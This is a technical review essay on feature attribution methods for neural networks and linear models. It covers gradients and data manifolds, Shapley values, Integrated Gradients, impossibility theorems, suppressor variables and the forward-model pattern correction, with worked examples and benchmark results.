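In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how close real networks' input gradients come to lying in the tangent space of the data. Their hypothesis is that a map is more structured and explanatory the more it lies in this space. To get images with known tangent spaces, they trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and used its decoder to generate new 1,024-pixel digits from 10 latent numbers. The decoder's derivatives give the tangent space at each image. They then trained a classifier on the generated digits, projected its gradients onto the tangent space, and divided the length of each projection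 by the length of the whole gradient. A ratio of 1 means that the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space. A random vector has a ratio of about √(10/1024), or 0.1.

| Map | Average fraction in the tangent space |
|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 |
| Gradient, standard training | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input, standard training | 0.40 |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 |

Gradients were better aligned than chance on all six datasets in the study, so training has some effect. But a gradient with a fraction of 0.31 has about 90 percent of its squared length off the surface, since 0.31 squared is about 0.1. Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to mislead it, raises the fraction to 0.68, but more than half of the squared length is still off the surface. In the standard network, alignment started at chance, rose quickly, and then declined as the network fitted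 the labels more closely.

In a user study, participants judged the tangent part of a map to be more structured than the orthogonal part in 580 of 600 comparisons, and never judged the reverse. This supports the hypothesis about what people find meaningful, but it is not evidence that the maps are correct. Bordt and colleagues make a similar point, noting that a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, although it has nothing to do with the model. They also proved that an accurate classifier's gradients need not align with the tangent space. In a problem they constructed, a classifier with no test errors has gradients inside the tangent space for almost half of the data and orthogonal to it for almost all of the rest.

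*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) reports a systematic source of misleading gradients. Each image had a digit in one half and the same uninformative patch in the other, placed at random. The gradients of standard networks highlighted both halves. Shah and colleagues explain that the network must respond to digits in either half, because other images have the digit where this one has the patch. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. So the part of a gradient that points off the surface can come from what the network learned from other data points, as well as from its random starting weights.

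Later measurements of alignment differ, partly because researchers define it differently. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, measured the same ratio for standard image classifiers and found it only slightly higher than for random vectors, at both low and high resolution. They took the tangent space from an image generator trained on public photographs, not on the classifiers' own training data, which may explain some of the misalignment.

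In *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026) reached a more favourable result for the hidden layers of a network trained on CIFAR10. Gradient descent changes a layer's weights by multiples of the activity entering it, so the learned part of the Jacobian should lie in the directions that this activity spans, apart from a random remainder from the start of training. They found that training concentrated the Jacobian in relatively few of the main directions of activity, though capturing it took substantially more of them than capturing the activity itself. Concentration in these directions is a looser standard than alignment with the tangent space. For instance, points on a circle span the whole plane, but the tangent space at each point is a single line. A Jacobian can therefore meet this standard and still point off a curved surface.

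Removing the off-surface part does not always help either. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, extended the argument of Anders and colleagues to the internal activations of language models. They proved that, under certain conditions, one can change the average Jacobian off the activation surface without changing the model's behaviour on the data. But a Jacobian-based interpretability tool worked substantially worse when they restricted it to the tangent space. They think the off-surface derivatives still reflect how the model was trained. Such derivatives can therefore help explain a particular network, even though another network with the same outputs on the data need not share them.

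## Why Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and feature ablation lack the guarantee

A gradient describes a network only near one input. Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and feature ablation compare the network's output at that input with its output at a reference, such as a recording in which every neuron is silent. This can reveal a dependence that the gradient misses, for example when the output has levelled off and its derivative is zero. But the comparison uses the network's outputs at inputs that may never occur in the data, and the data do not determine which reference to use.

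### From the baseline to the input

Let x be the input and b the baseline. To score input j, ablation replaces x_j with b_j and records the change in the output.

Integrated Gradients uses the derivatives along the whole straight line from b to x:

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points.

Shapley values start from a value function v(S), which specifies the output when only the inputs in the set S are present. In the simplest version, v(S) is the network's output with all other inputs at their baselines. The score of input j is a weighted average of v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) over every set S that excludes j. With D inputs, the weight is

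|S|! (D − |S| − 1)! / D!,

which is the probability that exactly the members of S come before j in a random order. There are 2^D possible sets, so Sarpong and Commey consider exact computation generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs.

For the function x₁²x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the methods all disagree:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
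| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Feature ablation | 1 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both add up changes in the model's output on the way from the baseline to the input, but the data give no reason to prefer one method's route over the other's. Integrated Gradients moves both inputs together along the diagonal, while Shapley values move one input at a time and average over the two orders. In each order, the input that moves last gets all the credit, so averaging gives each input half.

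In 1953, Shapley proved that for a given value function, only one scoring rule satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal scores, an input that never changes the value gets 0, and the scores for a weighted sum of value functions are the same weighted sum of their scores. Defenders of Shapley values often cite this theorem, but it doesn't establish which value function to use. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) adds that even with such axioms, the interpretation of Shapley values as measures of importance remains ambiguous.

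The baseline also affects which scores are zero. An input that equals its baseline gets 0 from all three methods, because replacing it with the baseline changes nothing. Suppose an encoder estimates that a rat is in the north of its box partly because a "south" place cell is silent. That cell scores 0 when the baseline is zero activity, however heavily the encoder relies on its silence. Its score is generally nonzero when the baseline is the cell's mean firing rate.

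For a linear function with weights w_j and baseline b, all three methods give feature j the score w_j(x_j − b_j). The weights are the function's gradient, so the scores are ambiguous in the same way as the gradient. For example, the encoders x₁ and 6x₁ − 5x₂ agree on all data from the line x₁ = x₂, but at the recording (1, 1), with a zero baseline, their scores are (1, 0) and (6, −5).

### Filling in absent inputs from the data

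We can avoid a fixed baseline by averaging the model's output over values of the absent inputs that occur in the data. The interventional version of Shapley values samples these values independently of the present inputs. In the observational version, v(S) is the conditional expectation E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average output among samples that share the values of the present inputs.

Chen and colleagues derived the interventional and observational Shapley values for linear models. The interventional score is β_j(x_j − μ_j), where β_j is the model's coefficient and μ_j is the input's mean. The observational score also depends on how the inputs vary together, and they computed it by assuming that the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution. One of their examples is the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), where each input has mean 0 and variance 1. If the inputs are independent,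 both methods give (1, 2, 3). If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, the observational scores are (1, 2 + ρ/2, 3 − ρ/2), so x₂ and x₃ each get 2.5 when they are perfectly correlated.

Observational Shapley values are better suited to thin data surfaces because they use the function only at inputs that can occur. If z has mean zero, the encoders x₁ and 6x₁ − 5x₂ both get observational scores of (½, ½) at the recording (1, 1). Either neuron alone determines z, so whichever comes first in the order receives all the credit. Both scores are correctly nonzero, since both neurons respond to z.

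However, correlated factors can produce the opposite error. Let neuron 1 equal z₁ and neuron 2 equal z₂, where the factors are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. Neuron 2 does not respond to z₁, so the corresponding entry of J_g is zero. Because the data fill the plane, x₁ is the only continuous encoder that returns z₁ exactly. At the recording (1, 1), this encoder's interventional Shapley scores are (1, 0), which correctly assign zero to neuron 2. Its observational scores are (0.6, 0.4). Neuron 2 gets a nonzero score because, when it is added first, conditioning on its value raises the expected value of z₁ from 0 to 0.8.

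Each version recovers the zero pattern in one of these examples and fails in the other. Chen and colleagues argue that this disagreement is not a fatal flaw in Shapley values, and they advise choosing a version by application. That is sensible when both scores are useful, but a researcher who wants the zeros of J_g would need to know in advance which version fails on their data.

### A zero score with a steep slope

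The scores can also be misleading when we know the function completely. Take f(x) = sin(2πx) at x = 1, with a baseline of 0. Ablation gives f(1) − f(0) = 0. With only one input, the Shapley value is the same difference, so it is also 0. Integrated Gradients gives 0 too, because it averages the slope over one full period, where the rises and falls cancel. But the slope at x = 1 is 2π, or about 6.28. A constant function also scores 0, so a user who sees only the score cannot distinguish a steep slope from no dependence.

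The result depends on the baseline. For the same function and input, the sine's score is 1 with a baseline of 0.75 and −1 with a baseline of 0.25.

A function that is flat near the input can also get any score. Suppose f changes linearly from 0 at x = 0 to any number c at x = 0.9, then stays at c. Near x = 1 the output does not change with x, yet the score is c. Even a network with two hidden units can represent this function exactly on the interval from 0 to 1.

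The sine's input still scores 0 if the network has a thousand other inputs that the function ignores. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers methods whose scores add up to the change in output from the baseline and that give 0 to any input the function never uses. If a function uses only x_j, such a method must give x_j the score f(x_j) − f(b_j), however many other inputs there are.

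### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind for methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline, which can be a single input or a distribution of inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the function is a sum of one-input functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, the score of each input depends only on its own function.

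Interventional Shapley values satisfy completeness and linearity, and so do Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) mistakenly describes the theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist. The theorem is about what users can learn from methods that have both.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the output behaves when input j moves by up to δ from its current value. The null hypothesis is that the model follows one candidate behaviour, such as "flat", and the alternative is that it follows another, such as "rising". The user applies a rule, possibly randomised, to the score to decide whether to reject the null. The rule's specificity is the probability that it keeps the null when the null is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that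 it rejects the null when the alternative is true. Each is measured on the least favourable model that fits the corresponding hypothesis. Any rule that ignores the score has a specificity and sensitivity that add up to 1. For example, tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always rejecting gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

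specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

It needs two assumptions. The first is that input j can take values somewhat beyond the neighbourhood of size δ and that the baseline gives some probability to those values, so a baseline consisting of a single input must lie outside the neighbourhood. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that follow either candidate behaviour inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately large networks of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) satisfy this.

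The proof generalises the flat function above. For any behaviour near x and any target score, we can leave the function unchanged near x and change its slope further away, which shifts its average over the baseline, until the output at x minus that average equals the target. Doing this for both candidate behaviours with the same target gives two models that behave differently near x but have the same score. A rule that uses only the score must reject the null with the same probability p for both, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

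Ablation is not complete, as the scores (1, 1) for x₁²x₂ show, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. The argument still applies to ablation with a single baseline input, because the models in the proof depend only on input j, and for such models ablation gives the same score as a complete method.

A plain gradient passes the same kind of test if the neighbourhood is small enough, because it measures the local slope directly. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the more complex methods can be less reliable than the gradient for local questions.

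A worst-case result might depend on a few contrived models, so the analysis also covers an average over simple ones. One example uses the functions ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a baseline distribution with mean 0 and mean square m between ½ and 1. The slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a exceeds ½. The score is a(1 − m) − 1, which is positive only when a exceeds 1/(1 − m), which is greater than 2. The score therefore has the wrong sign for every a from ½ to 2, which accounts for at least 28 percent of the models.

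### Experiments on eight datasets

The theorem allows any model in a rich class, but training might produce only well-behaved models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10). Average test accuracy ranged from 80 percent for credit and CIFAR10 to 100 percent for wine. The abalone networks, which predict a number, had a mean squared error of 4.5.

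For each network, they took 20 test examples and varied one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range to measure the true local behaviour. They then tested whether the attribution score could be used to answer two questions. The first was whether raising the input increases the output more than lowering it does, which matters to a loan applicant deciding what to change. The second was whether the output is unusually sensitive to the input, meaning that it varies more than it does for 80 percent of comparable changes. For each question, they tried 40 score thresholds and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate, where random guessing gives a diagonal line.

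The curves for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients lay near the diagonal in almost all experiments. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zero than with each input's minimum value, though both were often close to guessing. On the tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs at nearby inputs). On the images, all methods were close to guessing.

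These results are good evidence that the theorem applies beyond contrived functions, but they only cover small changes in one input. The scores may still work well for users who want to know why an output differs from a distant reference, which is a different question.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their class is not rich enough to satisfy the second assumption. For a linear model, the score of feature j is w_j(x_j − b_j), so anyone who knows the input x and the baseline b can divide the score by x_j − b_j to recover the weight w_j exactly, unless that difference is zero.

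The theorem also concerns the score at a single input, whereas the zero pattern concerns the whole data support. The sine scores 0 at x = 1 but 1 at x = 0.25. If the data fill a box that contains the baseline, and ablating x_j never changes the output in the box, then the function does not depend on x_j there. So a column of zeros across many inputs is much better evidence than one zero, provided the data fill the box.

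The theorem doesn't cover observational Shapley values either. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them but leave it to future work because it would need a different proof.

They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For instance, to find out whether an output is sensitive to an input, we can evaluate the model at random nearby points and see whether the output changes. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and we want to detect a change of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. By their formula, five evaluations detect it with a probability of about 92 percent and never give a false positive. For ten inputs that vary together, the same task takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. This test is possible because the output's rate of change is limited, but the impossibility result for attribution scores still holds under a similar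 limit.

### Replies and later work

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines which assumptions make explanations informative, meaning that they rule out some pattern of predictions on other data points that the explained prediction alone would allow. Interventional Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but become informative once the depth has a known limit. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but become informative if both the gradient and its rate of change have known limits. Without these limits, any finite number of explanations is as uninformative as one.

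Günther and colleagues also proved that interventional Shapley values are uninformative for data on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, the same line as in the two-neuron example, when the functions are constant on each cell of a grid and average zero over the data. This holds even though the class of functions is simple, because one can change a function off the diagonal to produce the desired scores without changing any prediction on the data. They still consider these methods reasonable heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, but recommend that explanations in high-stakes settings come with information about the model's complexity.

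Shapley values are easiest to justify for an additive model, which is a sum of one-input functions. The interventional score of x_j is then the value of x_j's function minus that function's average, a natural measure of x_j's contribution. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) extends this to other models by splitting a function into parts that depend on one input, on two inputs, and so on. Shapley values are weighted sums of these parts, so they can be motivated without imagining absent inputs. But a function can be split in different ways, each corresponding to a value function, so the user still has to choose a value function.

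Other defenders of Shapley values propose changing the definition of the scores. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, accept that current scores can mislead decision-makers but argue for redefining them rather than abandoning Shapley values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) offers a definition that avoids all known unsatisfactory cases and identifies families of classifiers for which computing the new scores is feasible. It also proposes changes to existing software that remove some known limitations with a negligible effect on performance.

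Caraker and colleagues argue that the scores are correct for each individual model and that the problem is relying on just one. When inputs are strongly correlated, retraining with another random seed can reverse their ranking. They found this instability in 68 percent of 77 public datasets, and they recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties. In the two-neuron example, averaging would help if the starting weights varied symmetrically around zero, because the average would approach (½, ½). Averaging would not remove an error that all the training runs share.

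Most of these repairs aim to describe trained models more accurately. Even a perfect description of a model can assign zero attribution where the process behind the data has a real connection. For example, it would assign zero to neuron 2 for the earlier encoder x₁/3, which ignores that neuron. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both make the opposite error by crediting suppressor variables, which are inputs unrelated to the target that a model uses to cancel noise.

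## Weights that predict a factor and weights that generate the data

Suppose one sensor records a signal s plus a disturbance d, such as a heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

Subtracting the second recording from the first gives s = x₁ − x₂, so a perfect predictor of s has weights (1, −1). If s and d vary independently and continuously, the recordings fill the plane, and every differentiable encoder that returns s has this gradient. The gradient is therefore identifiable, unlike in the earlier example with two identical neurons. But it is the wrong map of how the data are generated, because it gives x₂ a nonzero weight even though s never enters x₂.

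The second sensor is a **suppressor variable**, because the predictor uses it only to cancel the disturbance in the first. The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) wrote for brain researchers. These researchers often took a large classifier weight on a sensor as a sign that the brain region under it was involved in the task.

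Inverting the full Jacobian gives the right answer. An encoder that recovers both factors returns x₁ − x₂ for s and x₂ for d, so J_f is:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| estimate of s | 1 | −1 |
| estimate of d | 0 | 1 |

Its inverse is J_g:

| | s | d |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |

The column for s is correctly (1, 0). The encoder's Jacobian has a nonzero entry for s and x₂, even though s does not affect x₂, and a zero entry for d and x₁, even though d does affect x₁.

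The inversion requires the row for the disturbance d, even if only s is of interest. An encoder that returns only s has the single row (1, −1), whose pseudo-inverse is (½, −½), which still links s to x₂. The same concern applies to xCEBRA's Inverted Neuron Gradient, the nonlinear counterpart of this inversion.

### From a backward model to a forward model

Haufe and colleagues call x = As + ε a **forward model** because it describes how the factors s produce the data x, plus noise ε. A **backward model**, ŝ = Wᵀx, estimates the factors from the data. In the linear case, A is the Jacobian of the mixing function and Wᵀ is the Jacobian of the encoder. The columns of A are called activation patterns, and those of W extraction filters.

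A filter has to amplify the signal and cancel the noise, so its weights depend on both. In another of their examples, the mean of channel 1 is 1.5 in one experimental condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 has the same mean in both. The noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 and gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

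To get from W to A, take all variables to have mean zero and look for a forward model of the *estimated* factors, x = Aŝ + ε, in which ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. Multiply both sides by ŝᵀ and average over the data. The noise term vanishes, which leaves

Cov(x, ŝ) = A Cov(ŝ).

Because ŝ = Wᵀx, the left side equals Cov(x)W. Multiplying on the right by the inverse of Cov(ŝ) gives the correction:

A = Cov(x) W Cov(ŝ)⁻¹.

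A least-squares regression of each channel on the estimated factors gives the same matrix.

In the two-sensor example, let s and d be independent with variance 1. Then Cov(x) has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Dividing by the variance of ŝ, which is 1, gives the pattern (1, 0). The correction gives the right column without an estimate of d, which the pseudo-inverse needs.

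It can do this because s and d are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.5, the same calculation gives (1.5, 0.5), and x₂ gets a nonzero score again. Haufe and colleagues do not consider this a misinterpretation, since x₂ is then statistically related to s, but the entry of J_g is still zero. Estimating d as well would solve the problem, because with as many linearly independent factors as channels, the formula reduces to the ordinary inverse, whatever the correlation between the factors.

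The correction can also miss a nonlinear dependence. If a neuron's activity is z² and z is distributed symmetrically around zero, the covariance between them is zero, so the neuron gets a score of zero even though z alone determines its activity.

If ordinary least squares produced the weights for a single known target, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with that target, which a researcher can compute without training a decoder. The correction is more useful when the factor is unknown and a model has to estimate it. Haufe and colleagues stress that the pattern is then only as accurate as the estimate. The pattern is unique for a given set of filters, but filters that extract the wrong factor yield the pattern of that wrong factor.

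The method was tested on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels. Each recording was 10 percent signal, 60 percent distractor and 30 percent other noise. The table shows the average correlation between each map and the true pattern of the signal.

| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, logistic regression without a penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, with a penalty that favours sparsity | 0.65 |
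| Weights, with a penalty on squared size | 0.76 |
| Corrected patterns, all three classifiers | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The penalties improved the weights, but all three classifiers still put large and stable weights on a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor. Haufe and colleagues conclude that regularisation does not make the weights of a backward model interpretable. The two-sensor example shows why, since only one linear encoder returns s exactly and a penalty can change its weights only by making the estimate of s worse.

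Their test on real data used a five-minute recording of electrical activity on the scalp of a person resting with closed eyes. They extracted five rhythmic components and measured how well a single electrical source in the brain could explain each component's pattern and filter. The correlations were 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns and 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters. The true sources were unknown, but the patterns' close match to the physics of the head makes them much more plausible maps than the filters. The correction is now available in standard software for brain research. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings through the MNE-Python toolbox.

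### What the standard methods do with a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores that popular attribution methods give to a suppressor. In their problem, the target y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, x₁ = y + η₁, and x₂ = η₂. The noise terms η₁ and η₂ have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c. The best classifier has weights

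w₁ = α, w₂ = −αk,

where k = cσ₁/σ₂ and α = 1/√(1 + k²), which scales the weights to length 1.

The last column of the table gives the formulas' values for the input (1, 1) with c = 0.8, σ₁² = 0.8 and σ₂² = 0.5. The weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative input's.

| Method | What it measures | Score of x₂ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
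| Gradient | Local slope | −αk | −0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | Average slope times change in input | −αkx₂ | −0.71 |
| Partial dependence | Average output at this x₂, with x₁ drawn independently | −αkx₂ | −0.71 |
| Interventional Shapley values | Average contribution, with absent inputs drawn independently | −αkx₂ | −0.71 |
| Observational Shapley values | Average contribution, with absent inputs drawn given the present ones | ½α(c²h − kx₂) | −0.32 |
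| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error when w₂ is set to 0 | α²c²σ₁² | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error when x₂ is shuffled | 2α²c²σ₁² | 0.51 |
| Pattern | The correction of Haufe and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal plot | Average output among samples with this x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| FIRM | Standard deviation of that average | 0 | 0 |

Here h is the expected value of η₁ given x₁, so the observational Shapley value of the suppressor also depends on the other input. (Wilming and colleagues print a formula with squared inputs for Integrated Gradients. The table uses the standard result for a linear model, which is also nonzero.)

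LIME and counterfactual explanations also attribute importance to the suppressor. The weights of LIME's local linear model are roughly proportional to the gradient. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that flips the decision. This change follows the direction of the weights, so in the example it alters x₂ slightly more than x₁.

Shapley values can also divide up R², the share of the target's variance that a model explains. The suppressor then scores zero if every calculation uses the same trained model, but not if the researcher trains a new model for each subset of inputs.

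The methods that give x₂ a score of zero relate x₂ by itself to the output or the target. Observational Shapley values also measure what x₂ adds once x₁ is known, and x₂ then carries information about y, so its score is not zero. Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to the use of statistics from the training data, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because observational Shapley values use those statistics too.

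*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates this with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise blood glucose but are independent of each other in the example. Once the glucose reading is known, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because the breakfast already explains a high reading. Observational Shapley values therefore associate carbohydrates with a lower risk of diabetes, and a reader could take the breakfast to be protective.

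Looking at one input at a time avoids this error but misses interactions. Suppose two inputs are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. The target can't be predicted from either input alone, even though the two together determine it. Martin and Haufe criticise one-at-a-time corrections for this reason. Their alternative sets the other inputs by intervention instead of observing them, so a glucose reading set by hand no longer carries information about breakfast or diabetes. Carbohydrates then score zero. This method requires the user to know the causal structure of the data, which generally can't be determined from observations alone.

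### Extending the correction to nonlinear models

PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and colleagues introduced in 2018, extend the idea to deep networks. PatternNet passes activation patterns backwards through the network instead of weights, and PatternAttribution passes back the product of weights and patterns. Both give the suppressor a score of zero in the linear problem of Wilming and colleagues, but they have performed less well on nonlinear tests with suppressors.

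Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose PatternLocal, which applies the correction separately around each input:

1. Fit a linear model with weights w to the network's behaviour near the input, using a method such as LIME.
2. Compute this linear model's output, ỹ = w·x, for the training samples, and give samples near the input more weight.
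3. Regress the features of those samples on ỹ. With a penalty of strength λ on squared size, the resulting map is

a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ),

where the covariance and variance use the sample weights from step 2. This is the formula of Haufe and colleagues for a single factor, with local statistics and a penalty. The regression uses ỹ and not the true label because the map is meant to explain the model.

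Their worked example has two independent signals and a disturbance:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d.

The label is the sign of s₁s₂, an XOR problem in which neither signal is informative alone. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁s₂, so its sign gives the label. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), which generally gives the suppressor x₃ a nonzero score. The gradient's entries w₁, w₂ and w₃ always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The covariance of x₃ with ỹ is the variance of d times this sum, so PatternLocal gives x₃ a score of zero. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, the average score of x₃ was close to zero.

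However, the algebra uses covariances from the whole dataset, and giving nearby samples more weight changes them. Suppose all three sources are normal with variance 1, and the gradient at some point is proportional to (1, 0, −1). With Gaussian sample weights of width 1, the exact PatternLocal map without a penalty is proportional to (5, 1, −2). The suppressor's score falls from 100 percent of x₁'s score to 40 percent, or to about 9 percent with a width of 3. A wider neighbourhood lowers the suppressor's score further but makes the explanation less local.

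### Tests on images with known answers

XAI-TRIS is a set of synthetic image tasks for testing attribution methods. Each image contains T-shaped or L-shaped figures made of four blocks on a noisy background, and a correct attribution map highlights the pixels of the figures. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel in half of the tasks and smoothed in the others. Smoothing makes a background pixel resemble the noise under a nearby figure, so a network can use that pixel as a suppressor. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) note in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* that some attribution methods did worse in the original study of these tasks than edge detectors, which ignore the model.

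Gjølbye and colleagues used 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels and networks with at least 90 percent accuracy. They compared maps on two measures, and lower is better for both. **Earth mover's distance** measures how much importance must be moved, and how far, to put it on the correct pixels. The other measure is the share of importance outside those pixels. The tasks had figures in fixed places (linear), pairs of figures whose combination of signs determined the class (XOR), or figures in random positions and orientations.

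PatternLocal did clearly better than all other methods on the XOR and random-position tasks, except that it did not beat the edge detectors when the figures moved and the background was smoothed. In a further XOR test, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise, and PatternLocal stayed stable while all the other methods got worse. This is good evidence that it handles suppressors better than the others. But its maps also showed some of their clearest improvements on independent noise, where there are no suppressors, so part of its advantage must have another source, such as averaging over many training images.

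The second test used 7,500 brain scans of 128 × 128 pixels, with three to five artificial lesions each, and a network that distinguished compact lesions from irregular ones. PatternLocal and LIME scored small patches of each image, called superpixels, instead of single pixels. Gjølbye and colleagues evaluated whole maps and then only the parts that scored above 0.9 on a scale up to 1.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Share outside lesions, whole map | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside lesions, scores above 0.9 |
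|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

On whole maps, PatternLocal was worse than both gradient methods and barely better than LIME. Above the threshold it had the lowest distance of all nine methods, but 83 percent of its remaining importance lay outside the lesions. For Integrated Gradients the share was 54 percent, though it varied greatly between images. Gjølbye and colleagues defend the threshold by arguing that users often look only at the most important patches. That is reasonable, but the results don't support their general conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods.

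Tuning is also a practical obstacle, because a researcher with real brain scans has no correct maps to tune against. In the experiments, settings such as the width of the neighbourhood were chosen by comparing maps with the correct pixels on separate validation images. PatternLocal had four such settings, LIME had one, and the plain gradient had none. The XOR calculation shows that the width matters.

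Clark and colleagues tried to remove the correlations before training by applying five decorrelating transformations to small XAI-TRIS images. They then tested 16 attribution methods. Three of the transformations brought average attribution performance almost back to its level on independent noise, which supports the view that correlated noise causes much of the drop in performance. The benefit varied considerably across attribution methods and networks.

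### Should a map show suppressors?

*Explainable AI needs formalization*, by Haufe et al., argues that methods which credit suppressors are unfit for many of their intended purposes. It asks that a method treat an input as important only if the input is statistically associated with the target. In one of its examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age might reject a sound model, and a scientist might start looking for an effect of age on the disease.

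One reply is that a map of the model should show age because the model uses it. In the two-sensor example, if the second sensor fails and reads zero, the output becomes s + d instead of s. An engineer who maintains a brain–computer interface needs to know this. The engineer can see it from the weights (1, −1), but could wrongly infer from the pattern (1, 0) that the second sensor is dispensable.

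*Explainable AI needs formalization* accepts that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, for instance to remove the unused ones, but it questions what "using" a feature means. In a close variant of the two-sensor example, it argues that interventions on the suppressor would not affect the model's output. This is true of changes in the world, because a stronger heartbeat raises x₁ and x₂ equally and leaves their difference the same, but changing only the recorded value of x₂ shifts the output by the same amount in the opposite direction. The two sides are largely answering different questions, one about the process that generates the data and one about the trained model.

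Some audits need both the weights that predict a factor and the weights that generate the data. Suppose an attribution map highlights a watermark in photographs. The classifier may be using the watermark as a shortcut because it appears mostly in one class, or only to cancel noise. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that attribution methods alone cannot distinguish these cases. For a well-fitted linear model, comparing the weights with the corrected pattern would help, because the watermark has a nonzero weight in both cases but a zero entry in the pattern if it only cancels noise.

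## How contrastive training recovers latent factors

Inverting an encoder's Jacobian can reveal how the data arise only if the encoder has recovered all the latent factors. When the mixing function is nonlinear, no method can identify these factors from independent recordings, however many there are, without labels or assumptions about the data-generating process. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2023) traces this negative result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999).

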